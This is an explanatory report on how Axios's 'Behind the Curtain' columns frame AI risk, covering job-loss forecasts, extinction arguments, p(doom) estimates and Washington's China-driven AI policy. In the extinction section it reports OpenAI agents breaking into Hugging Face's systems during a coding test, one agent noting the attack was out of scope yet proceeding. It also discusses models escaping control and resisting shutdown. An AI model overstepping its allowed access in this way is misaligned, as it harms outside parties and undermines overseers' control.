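# How Mike Allen's Axios columns frame AI risk and policy for Washington

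## What are the "Behind the Curtain" columns?

"Behind the Curtain" is a column about politics and business by Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei, two of the three founders of the American news company Axios. It appears on Axios's website and often leads Axios AM, Allen's daily morning newsletter. The column regularly covers national politics, as in "America's great political implosion" and "The cost of blind loyalty", published on 25 and 26 June 2026 and both listed as two-minute reads. Since 2024, many columns have been about artificial intelligence (AI): the jobs it may take, the chance that people will lose control of it, its use in cyberattacks or in making a disease, and how the president and Congress are responding.

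Allen and VandeHei write for officials, lawmakers, lobbyists and executives. Few of them have reason to read research papers on AI, but many will help decide how the government treats AI. A short column may be the only thing they read about it that day.

### The authors and their readers

Both men became well known at Politico, a publication about national politics. VandeHei had covered the White House for the Washington Post and left in 2006 to help found Politico. Allen, who had reported for the Post, the New York Times and Time, joined for the launch in 2007 and wrote Playbook, a daily newsletter for people who work in politics. In April 2010 the New York Times Magazine profiled Allen under the headline "The Man the White House Wakes Up To".

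They left Politico in 2016 and founded Axios that year with Roy Schwartz, a Politico colleague. The site went live in 2017, and Axios AM became Allen's successor to Playbook. In 2022 Cox Enterprises bought Axios for $525 million, taking 70 per cent of the company, and the founders and staff kept the rest. VandeHei is chief executive and Allen is executive editor, so the column's writers also run the company that publishes it. Axios earns its money from sponsored newsletters, advertisements that resemble its own items, events and subscriptions. It also has a paid deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which VandeHei defended in the Columbia Journalism Review in August 2026.

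It is harder to say how many people read Axios AM than who they are. In November 2017 Axios reported 200,000 subscribers, who on average opened 52 per cent of the emails it sent them, but that count is old and covers all eleven newsletters Axios then had. The newsletter's contents give a better idea of who reads it. On 24 February 2026, the day of the president's State of the Union address, Axios (2026) ran a "First in AM" item on the White House digital team's plan to turn its social media channels into "Trump TV" for twelve hours. The White House presumably let Axios AM have the news first because it expected the people it wanted to reach to be reading. VandeHei also writes Axios C-Suite, a weekly newsletter for chief executives.

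Allen and VandeHei sign "Behind the Curtain" jointly and write as "we", so the views in it belong to both of them. Not all their writing on AI is joint. In June 2026, Axios AM led with "Confessions of an AI lab rat", in which VandeHei alone described a year of obsessive AI use (Axios, 2026). The columns draw on the work of Axios reporters, whom Allen and VandeHei usually name.

Axios labels the pieces as columns, and their authors use them to argue for positions. VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* of 24 November 2026 ends with three recommendations for the country's leaders. But the page's machine-readable tags, which search engines and other software use, file it under "Politics & Policy" and give its opinion status as "false". This may be an unexamined default setting, but it suits a genre that combines reporting with advocacy. In one of the three recommendations, VandeHei and Allen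 demand that Congress put AI ahead of all other business for now and report that President Trump's top cyber officials "privately agree with us".

### Smart Brevity

Axios has trademarked its house format, Smart Brevity. VandeHei, Allen and Schwartz set out its rules in a 2022 book of the same name. They say a piece needs four parts: a title of no more than six strong words, one sharp opening sentence giving the news, a line of context under the words "Why it matters", and an offer to "go deeper". Anything else should be included only if it is necessary, preferably as a bullet point.

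The AI columns follow this closely. Eleven of the twelve titles in the table below have six words or fewer. The openings are written to be memorable. The column of 24 February 2026 begins "If AI were a politician, it'd be headed for a landslide defeat", and the *Behind the Curtain* column of 8 December 2025 starts with Trump betting the presidency and the Republican Party's future on AI. Numbered or counted lists are also common. The *Behind the Curtain* column of 29 April 2026 is organized around "six facts", and the one of 9 July 2026 around three trends.

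Each issue of *Axios AM* opens with a "Smart Brevity count", which gives its word count and reading time. Allen's *Axios AM* of 2 December 2026 was listed at 1,978 words and seven and a half minutes, or about 260 words a minute. "Behind the Curtain" is usually the lead item, under the heading "1 big thing". The column of 24 November is about 450 words long, which takes less than two minutes to read at that pace. The column sometimes continues into the second item, as it did in Allen's *Axios AM* of 22 November 2026, where a line told readers that it continued below.

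Within an item, bold labels show what kind of statement comes next. The examples here are from the *Behind the Curtain* columns of 27 February 2024 and 2 December 2026.

| Label | What it introduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why it matters | The significance of the news, straight after the opening | 2024: most people dismiss talk of extinction, so the makers' own warnings deserve a hearing |
| The big picture | Wider context | 2024: the world is changing too fast to take in |
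| Driving the news | The recent event behind the column | 2026: AI companies spoke out on regulation within hours of one another |
| Reality check | A fact to set against what came before | 2026: an earlier round of such appeals produced no new laws |
| The other side | An opposing view | 2026: a Trump adviser calls the proposals a way to shut out start-ups |
| Between the lines | Motives, or what people leave unsaid | 2024: belief in AI's vast power flatters those who build it |
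| Behind the scenes | What people do or think in private | 2026: staff at two companies doubt that their best models are safe to release |
| Threat level | How serious a danger is now | 2026: unreleased models found a new way to attack encryption standards |
| What we're watching | What may come next | 2024: OpenAI's attempts to build trust |
| The bottom line | A closing judgement or quotation | 2026: perhaps people should believe the companies |

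Allen and VandeHei do not use every label every time, and they make up new ones. Allen's *Axios AM* of 4 December 2026 puts the week's events under "The drama". "When reality shouts", the column of 24 November, has "Why it matters" near the top, a "Go deeper" link at the end, and none of the others.

### The AI terms and the columns

In most of these columns, "AI" means large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their makers then train them further to answer questions, write software and follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, runs on one, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are others. Engineers do not write out a model's behaviour rule by rule, so they can build one without knowing exactly how it arrives at its answers. The *Behind the Curtain* column of 4 September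 2026 is about this gap in their understanding.

People in the field call the most capable models "frontier" models and the companies that build them "labs". Three executives appear repeatedly: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The *Behind the Curtain* column of 16 July 2026 introduces them as the three men "racing hardest to build superhuman AI".

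An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, whereas a chatbot gives answers and leaves the user to decide what to do with them. Axios, for example, describes OpenClaw as software that gives agents "hands" on a user's own computer, where they can manage files, run commands and send messages to colleagues. Agents matter especially to the columns on security, because an agent that can repair a computer system by itself may also be able to break into one.

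Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Allen and VandeHei also call it "superhuman intelligence" or "superhuman AI". It does not exist yet, but the labs are openly trying to build it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI is aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, with one ending in which the developers slow down and another in which they race. Allen and VandeHei's column of 22 November 2026 also has "AI 2027" in its title, but it is about cyberattacks.

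The last term is p(doom), which borrows the notation for probability and means a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. In February 2024 Allen and VandeHei reported Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 per cent. Such a number is a judgement and can't be calculated from past cases. People often use "doom" to mean human extinction, but sometimes they mean a lesser disaster, so two people who both answer "10 per cent" may be estimating the chance of different outcomes.

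The table lists a selection of the AI columns from February 2024 to early December 2026. It includes one of the most widely discussed, "A white-collar bloodbath" (May 2025), about Amodei's forecast for office jobs. Nvidia, in the last row, is the American company that makes most of the chips that run large AI models. The titles for 24 February, 2 December and 4 December 2026 are the ones used in the newsletter.

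| Date | Title | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2024 | AI's doom or boom | Whether AI will save or destroy humanity, in its makers' words |
| 28 May 2025 | A white-collar bloodbath | The loss of entry-level office jobs |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump bets party, presidency on AI | Trump's alliance with AI companies |
| 24 February 2026 | AI's biggest threats | AI's unpopularity with voters |
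| 29 April 2026 | We've been warned | The speed of AI, company secrecy, public resentment |
| 9 July 2026 | Three big AI trends collide | American and Chinese advances, and government controls |
| 16 July 2026 | AI godfathers converge on regulations | The support of three lab heads for regulation |
| 4 September 2026 | AI creators race to understand their creations | How little the makers understand their models |
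| 22 November 2026 | AI 2027: The reckoning | AI-driven cyberattacks |
| 24 November 2026 | When reality shouts | AI risk as a present problem, and steps for Washington |
| 2 December 2026 | AI leaders beg: Stop us, please! | The labs' requests for regulation |
| 4 December 2026 | Trump's crises | Republican anger at Trump over Nvidia chips and China |

### Framing

Two columns can be equally accurate about AI and leave a reader with opposite ideas of what to do. Media scholars study this as framing, and many start from a definition by political communication scholar Robert Entman in his 1993 article *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*. Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. Writers do this by repeating a point, tying it to a familiar symbol, or choosing where to put it. The effect of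 placement is one reason to study a format with a fixed place for "Why it matters."

On this account, a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage of the Cold War, in which reporters treated civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause. They judged the rebels to be godless aggressors, and the remedy that followed was American support for the other side. A text need not do all four, and a single sentence may do several.

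Entman borrowed a demonstration of the effect from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had one chance in three of saving all 600 and two chances in three of saving nobody. In this version, 72 per cent chose the first. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes to another group by the number of deaths, so that the first meant 400 people would certainly die. Only 22 per cent chose it.

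Journalists who frame a story differently usually choose different facts as well as different words. Suppose a lab announces a model too powerful to release, which is one of the six facts in the April 2026 column. Two writers could frame this differently without either writing anything false. One may present the model as the problem, the race between companies as the cause, and regulation as the remedy. Another may recall how often technology companies have exaggerated, treat the announcement as marketing, and recommend only doubt.

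The sections below use Entman's four questions to analyze the columns: what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame or credit, and what should happen next. The answers may well differ from one column to another, because AI poses different dangers. Retraining office workers, for example, could help with job losses but would do nothing to prevent human extinction.

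## How do the columns weigh lost jobs against human extinction?

Allen and VandeHei do not rank the two dangers in any of the columns discussed here. Readers have to infer a ranking from which danger they put first in a column and how definite a remedy they propose for it. They put extinction first in 2024 and lost jobs first for most of 2025. By September 2026 they were putting extinction first again, but still proposed little to prevent it.

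### The jobs forecast

In their 28 May 2025 column, "A white-collar bloodbath", VandeHei and Allen reported Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He thought it very possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year while a fifth of people were out of work.

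VandeHei and Allen describe in four steps how AI would displace workers. The labs keep improving their models, which match people at more and more tasks. The government, afraid of losing ground to China or of alarming workers, neither regulates AI nor warns the public. Most Americans pay little attention. Then, "almost overnight", employers see how much they could save, stop hiring, and replace existing staff with AI agents.

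They wrote that the first three steps were already happening, but they had less evidence for the fourth, which would cause mass unemployment. They had talked to "scores" of chief executives, all of whom were trying to work out when AI could replace workers. They listed recent job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike, but quoted only CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, as linking its cuts to AI. They also disclosed that Axios asks its managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before it approves the post. That may be the best evidence in the column, because they knew the policy at first hand.

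The word "overnight" is accurate only if employers are all waiting for AI to cross the same threshold and will act as soon as it does. If AI gets good at some parts of a job years before others, employers will probably change jobs gradually, and workers will have more time to adapt. VandeHei and Allen accept that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed over the long run, but they think AI is different because it could arrive so fast and affect so many occupations at once.

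VandeHei and Allen returned to the subject twice in late October 2025. In *Ever-growing AI inequality gap* (2025), they focused less on the number of jobs than on who gains. Elon Musk and Senator Bernie Sanders agree on little, they wrote, but both warn that robots could take so many jobs that America might have to pay people not to work. They called that a hypothetical, but considered the growing gap between people with a stake in AI companies and everyone else already real. Amodei had made a related point in May, saying that democracy depends on ordinary people having the leverage they get from creating economic value.

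Days later, VandeHei and Allen published "How an AI job apocalypse unfolds", prompted by Amazon's decision to cut 14,000 white-collar jobs. They added JPMorgan, Walmart, PwC and Nestlé to the list of companies that were cutting staff or slowing hiring and had mentioned AI or automation. But an employer may find it easier to blame AI than weak sales or earlier over-hiring, a point Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, made in a 2026 Axios news report, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. She thought AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any layoff, and that some layoffs helped to pay for AI itself.

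### How the forecast has done so far

David Sacks, the White House AI czar, rejected the forecast within two weeks. Ryan Struyk reported for CNN that Sacks did not expect a "giant wave of unemployment" or a 20 per cent unemployment rate, because replacing a whole job is much harder than replacing pieces of it. HRD's *White House AI czar downplays AI's impact on employment* includes his further argument that AI will make workers more productive, as every earlier technological revolution did. His point about whole jobs is the stronger of the two because it challenges the idea of a single threshold. VandeHei and Allen had already answered the historical argument.

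In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, came to a conclusion much closer to Sacks's than to Amodei's. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his essay, which drew on 18 months of the company's research. McCrory found that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. If AI were replacing people, unemployment should have risen faster in jobs where customers use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks, but it had not. McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven, and there is no occupation in the Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task.

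McCrory did report one worrying sign, that hiring of young workers had softened over the previous year in the jobs most exposed to AI. These are the people Amodei was talking about, and the unemployment rate can leave them out, because a graduate who takes a bar job or stops looking for work does not count as unemployed. But in the same 2026 report, Axios noted that software engineering vacancies on the jobs site Indeed had risen by more than 18 per cent in a year, while vacancies overall had fallen by 4.3 per cent. Programming is one of the things AI does best, so if AI were simply replacing workers, we would not expect these vacancies to rise.

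The two best-known lab heads changed their wording in 2026. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in January. In May he said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 per cent and become roughly ten times as productive. But in June he argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Altman became more optimistic than Amodei, and told an interviewer he was "delighted to be wrong" in having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then.

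The latest official figures show no sign of a surge in unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on 4 December, puts the November rate at 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. But employers were hardly adding jobs, as payrolls changed by only 6,000. About 6.9 million people were unemployed, and that number would have to rise to about 17 million for the rate to reach 10 per cent, the bottom of Amodei's range.

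Counted from the column's date, the forecast window runs from 28 May 2026 to 28 May 2030. The forecast did not come true by the first date, but it still could by the second. Even then, the part about "entry-level white-collar jobs" will be hard to check, because official statistics have no such category. Amodei also said only that AI "could" cause the job losses he described.

### The extinction argument

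In February 2024 the order was reversed, with extinction ahead of jobs. VandeHei and Allen began "AI's doom or boom" with the possibility that AI wipes out the human species. Jobs came up only as "workforce disruption", one item in a list of practical problems from the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li. VandeHei and Allen passed on the warnings without judging whether they were true.

VandeHei and Allen made the case themselves in "What if they're right?", published in June 2025, a few weeks after the jobs column. The title comes from the same interview with Amodei, who thought people should ask that question before dismissing warnings like his as hype. VandeHei and Allen asked it about what they called the "most outlandish" claim about AI, that models could escape human control and threaten our existence. They relied partly on testimony, citing at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI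 companies over grave concerns and optimists such as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who still thought the underlying risk was high. Their argument has three premises.

One concern is that the builders do not understand their models. VandeHei and Allen had devoted a column to this earlier in the month, "The scariest AI reality". They wrote that the companies admit this but reply that people can tame a technology without fully understanding it. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But aspirin stayed the same during those decades, while the labs release new models every few months.

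VandeHei and Allen also reported an objection from researchers at Apple, who found that the accuracy of leading "reasoning" models collapsed to zero on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. The objection was that models that could not really think were unlikely to outwit anyone. This became less convincing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, while trying to solve a coding test. The labs have also put more effort into looking inside their models, which Google DeepMind does with tools it compares to a microscope. VandeHei and Allen wrote in "AI creators race to understand their creations" that every frontier lab had a team working on this by September 2026.

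The next premise is that companies will make the models act alone, because models must do long and complicated work with little supervision to be worth trillions of dollars. This is hard to dispute, since the companies already sell agents, which replace the office workers in the jobs columns. But VandeHei and Allen then go from models that work alone to models that act out of "self-interest". Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, see no reason why a superintelligent machine would have a built-in desire to preserve itself.

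Many AI safety researchers argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. VandeHei and Allen leave out this step, which the argument needs. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that an AI may not need self-interest to cause harm. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of the task, but it went ahead because the task seemed impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same.

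Finally, they argue that nobody could stop such a model. Stopping it would require a way to detect dangerous abilities before release, and then a "foolproof kill switch". Companies are under pressure to be first, a White House worried about China might reject any restraint, and China would have to use a kill switch too. These are mostly reasons people might choose not to stop AI, rather than reasons they would be unable to. Pichai's objection is about that choice. He argues that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after the Hugging Face break-in, which slightly supports his argument, but it acted only after the attack and on systems it could still shut down.

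Even if all three premises are true, humans could lose control of AI without dying out. VandeHei and Allen do not explain how losing control would lead to extinction.

### What the percentages refer to

The June 2025 column relies heavily on numbers, and the most important is Amodei's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. He has given an estimate several times, and Fortune (2023) published an early one. The familiar range of 10 to 25 per cent almost certainly comes from an October 2023 podcast, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), which has a chapter called "Probability of AI Catastrophe". The technology newsletter Newcomer quoted his words that month. VandeHei asked him again on stage in September 2025, and a colleague reported the exchange in Axios' *Amodei on AI*.

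| Date | Source | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Fortune | "maybe 10% or 20%" | That this "will go wrong" |
| October 2023 | Newcomer | 10–25% | Something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |
| February 2024 | VandeHei and Allen | 10–25% | AI "could destroy humanity" |
| June 2025 | VandeHei and Allen | "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5" | AI "wipes away our species" |
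| September 2025 | Axios | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

Only the two columns refer to the end of humanity. A catastrophe on the scale of civilization could be a war or a collapse that most people survive. The Blaze, a conservative news site, had already made the same change in 2023, when it put the same quotation under a headline about a one in four chance of destroying humanity. The change matters to VandeHei and Allen's argument because they go on to ask whether readers would board a plane at those odds, and people rarely survive a plane crash. They also lowered the top of the range from one in four to one in five.

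They treated Musk's estimate the same way. "The scariest AI reality" gives it as a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad", but "What if they're right?" gives it as a chance of up to 20 per cent that AI destroys the world. The columnists then attribute such odds to "the very makers of AI", although Pichai gave no number and their other figure came from Lex Fridman, a podcaster and researcher. On stage, Amodei told VandeHei that he hated the term p(doom) and put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75 per cent.

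VandeHei and Allen's July 2026 column about engineered disease, "AI titans' biggest private fear", draws on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It covered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. The 272 experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. VandeHei and Allen correctly report a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Without those efforts, both exceed 20 per cent.

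A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilization, such as the collapse of democracy. This definition is broader than most readers would expect. Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, would meet it. VandeHei and Allen give the first two parts of the definition, which makes them more careful than their own newsroom. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions".

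Saeri and colleagues point out that estimates for 2030 were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, in forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. The study has many hedges, although VandeHei and Allen write that the experts "aren't hedging". Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so no figure represents all 272. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of beliefs. They also warn that the categories overlap, so readers should not add the two 12 per cent figures together.

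VandeHei and Allen left out the figures that would best help a reader compare lost jobs with loss of control. Assuming efforts to reduce the risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 11 per cent from inequality and unemployment, and 9 per cent from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The experts did not treat lost jobs as minor beside the more dramatic risks. But these figures don't show that unemployment is the greater danger, because an economic harm can easily pass $100 billion, about a third of one per cent of what the United States produces in a year.

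### The remedies and the changing balance

To address lost jobs, VandeHei and Allen want AI companies and the government to warn workers, employers to teach workers to use AI, and Congress to learn about the subject, perhaps through a joint committee. They also want a debate about retraining and sharing the profits. The most specific idea is Amodei's "token tax", which would redistribute about 3 per cent of the revenue an AI company earns when people use its models.

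VandeHei and Allen write that a 3 per cent tax on AI revenue could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as Amodei expects. Every $100 billion of revenue would yield $3 billion, so raising $1 trillion in a year would take about $33 trillion of revenue, roughly the size of the American economy. The tax might raise trillions over several decades.

Congress could pass a token tax next year. It could also require a kill switch, as Representative Ted Lieu urged again in September 2026, but nobody knows how to build a foolproof one. VandeHei and Allen say that would require a much deeper understanding of the models, and in their September 2026 column on the subject they expect more research but propose no law. Most of the remedies for lost jobs would help people cope after AI arrives, whereas a remedy for extinction has to work beforehand. The obvious one is to slow down, but in 2025 VandeHei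 and Allen thought that would achieve little because China would keep racing ahead.

The columns' emphasis shifted back and forth between the two dangers. After the extinction column of 2024, they led with jobs in May 2025, extinction in two June columns, and jobs again in October. In January 2026 VandeHei and Allen led with Amodei's warning of "civilization-level damage". In "The AI twilight zone", from September 2026, they wrote that the public backlash had until then centred on tangible problems such as lost jobs and power bills. That week the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic, accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives". The company's alignment-science lead, Evan Hubinger, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the odds of that happening within ten years at over 10 per cent, an estimate that, unlike Amodei's, was about extinction.

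Some people dismissed the warning as marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. VandeHei and Allen reply that the labs are often warning about progress outsiders can't see, because they work with models weeks before the public sees them. That early access is a reason to listen to the labs, but it also means outsiders can't check their warnings.

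The evidence had moved in the same direction as the columns. In 2024 VandeHei and Allen had only quotations to support the fear of losing control of AI, but by September 2026 they could describe a real break-in, and unemployment had fallen. In "The AI twilight zone," VandeHei and Allen assign each fear to an imaginary person. A mid-career manager who uses AI mostly for searches and emails worries about losing a job, while an Anthropic data scientist who watches the models improve all day worries that the models will destroy humankind.

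## How do the columns explain Washington's conduct on AI?

The columns attribute Washington's conduct mainly to fear of China. In "Trump's America-First AI risk", published on 2 June 2025, VandeHei and Allen ask why the federal government has so little interest in regulating AI, why both parties are silent about the threat to jobs, and why Washington and Silicon Valley are merging. "It can all be traced to China," they write. Other columns also cite Trump's closeness to technology executives and how little Congress knows about AI.

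### The China explanation

VandeHei and Allen set out the theory behind trying to beat China to superhuman intelligence. In their account, China obtains American technology by stealing it and by requiring US companies that do business there to take government-backed partners. It uses this technology, and its power over its own market, to build up industries such as driverless cars, drones and batteries. Chinese firms then sell these products cheaply around the world, which undercuts competitors and gathers data. China already has the talent, political will and investment, and lacks only the best chips. If it gained a decisive lead in AI, the United States would lose its economic and military dominance, so on this theory any rule that slows an American lab helps China.

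Three days earlier, VandeHei and Allen (2025) had written in *The Great Fusing* that government and industry were merging because each needed the other. The government can't stay ahead of China without companies such as Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, and the companies can't grow without its help in getting energy, data, chips and minerals. The White House had championed Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project, and Trump had signed orders meant to quadruple nuclear power capacity by 2050. VandeHei and Allen also listed risks they thought the public was not discussing. AI technology sold to the Middle East could reach China, office workers could lose their jobs, the government could come to depend on a few companies, and citizens' private data could be exposed. They did not list losing control of AI, although they devoted a column to it a few weeks later.

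Fear of China explains some of Washington's conduct better than the rest. It is a plausible reason for the government to help companies build data centres, but a weaker reason for silence about jobs, because warning workers would not slow any lab. VandeHei and Allen's jobs column also gives a different reason for that silence, which is that officials do not want to alarm people. Nor does fear of China explain why Trump regulated less than Joe Biden, whose administration shared it. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes a January 2025 Axios report that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Yet Biden had asked developers to test their models for safety, in an order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

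VandeHei and Allen accept the race and criticise how Trump is running it. Tariffs and export controls cost American companies sales in China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the chip controls a failure that gave China more reason to develop its own industry. To make up for this, they argue, America needs to form a market as big as China's with Canada, Europe, the Middle East and India. Trump was instead taunting Canada about becoming an American state and ridiculing Europe as weak. The controls also work only if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands accept that their own firms will lose Chinese sales. Under "The other side", Trump's advisers reply that he will end up with a coalition on better terms for America, and an unnamed OpenAI official praises his AI diplomacy. Nobody in the column disputes that America is in a race it has to win.

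### Is there a race?

The column describes two races. VandeHei and Allen write about reaching superhuman intelligence first, but they quote Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, defining victory as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack". The stack is the chips, the models and the applications that run on them. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* quotes his colleague Sriram Krishnan saying more bluntly at an Axios event that "the metric is market share".

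The difference matters most for chips. If the goal is market share, selling Nvidia chips to China is progress, and Krishnan argues that it also takes revenue from Huawei, a Chinese chipmaker. If the goal is superhuman AI, the same sale gives a competitor the one thing it lacks. Amodei objected at the same event on similar grounds, saying that American chips help improve Chinese models. According to Transformer, Krishnan has also called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, a distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". So at least one of the officials whose conduct VandeHei and Allen explain by a race to superhuman AI did not think anyone was close to building it.

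Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, makes a detailed case for keeping an American lead in AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could do the work without them. The first country to have a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and combine software flaws by itself, could use it to break into other countries' infrastructure. If the United States and China are close, companies will feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments will hesitate to require them. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that lead, because Chinese labs compete with it.

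Even if Anthropic is right, this is a weak argument against regulation. A country that is a year or two ahead can use some of that time for testing. A 90-day government review before each release, which the White House considered in 2026, would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, or less if the labs kept training new models during the review. It would use up a much larger share of the present lead, which Anthropic puts at several months or more.

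Transformer argues that companies promoted the race because it helped them avoid regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would help China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every policy proposal. This is good evidence of a motive, but the companies' warnings about China could still be true. Anthropic does not fit the pattern, because it also cites China but asks for more government control, at least of chip exports.

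It is less clear whether China is trying to build superintelligence. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI across the economy. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese lab, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the supposed race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative".

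On the other hand, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Export controls limit how many advanced chips these companies can buy, so their modest spending doesn't show what they would do with more chips. But VandeHei and Allen were wrong to suggest that "virtually every person" who studies geopolitics sees the contest as they describe it. Transformer quotes researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, Brookings and Stanford who think Washington has misread what China wants from AI.

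The two governments have since talked about restraint. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these statements commits either country to slowing down, but they make it harder to assume, as VandeHei and Allen did in 2025, that China would race ahead whatever America did.

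### Trump, Sacks and Bannon

By December 2025 VandeHei and Allen were giving a second explanation, Trump's alliance with technology executives. "Trump bets party, presidency on AI" still mentions China but is mostly about this alliance. Trump won on working-class votes, they say, and then surrounded himself with moguls. Huang told them that Trump responds to his texts at any hour. AI companies got huge contracts, looser rules and some protection from tariffs, while Trump got their support, gifts and praise, along with an AI boom in an economy that was otherwise "treading water". The alliance may explain why Trump and Biden acted differently on AI, which fear of China can't explain.

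The column's opposing view comes from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, whose podcast "War Room" is influential among Trump's most committed supporters. Bannon told VandeHei and Allen that catering to Big Tech was a trap, because ordinary voters detest the "broligarchs", and that the executives would abandon Trump when the midterm campaign turned ugly. By choosing Bannon, they present the dispute over AI as one among Republicans about whether the policy will lose Trump his base. They quote no Democrats or safety researchers. They also write that "the data backs Bannon's fear", which was about AI, but the data they give are about job losses in manufacturing, which they attribute to Trump's tariffs.

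The columnists end by saying that Republicans will probably prosper if Sacks is right that AI brings growth and jobs, and that the result could be politically catastrophic if he is wrong. Sacks had been central to their account since *The Great Fusing*, which called him the "premier translator" between Silicon Valley and Washington. He left the post of AI czar in March 2026, having used up the 130 days that a special government employee may serve, and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 26 March that an administration official had confirmed his departure to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

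Sacks kept his influence over policy. Trump was due on 21 May to sign an order on government review of new AI models, but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). They had warned that 90 days, the planned length of the review, was a very long time in AI and that the review could slow American labs while China raced ahead, according to the Axios reporter Zachary Basu (2026) in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*.

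On 16 September 2026, the week after Coxon quit Anthropic, Sacks blamed advocacy campaigns and the media for public alarm about AI. Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*, reported that Sacks saw no need for new regulation and said developers would be liable for any problems. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Two days earlier, Trump had called AI executives' requests for federal rules a "hoax".

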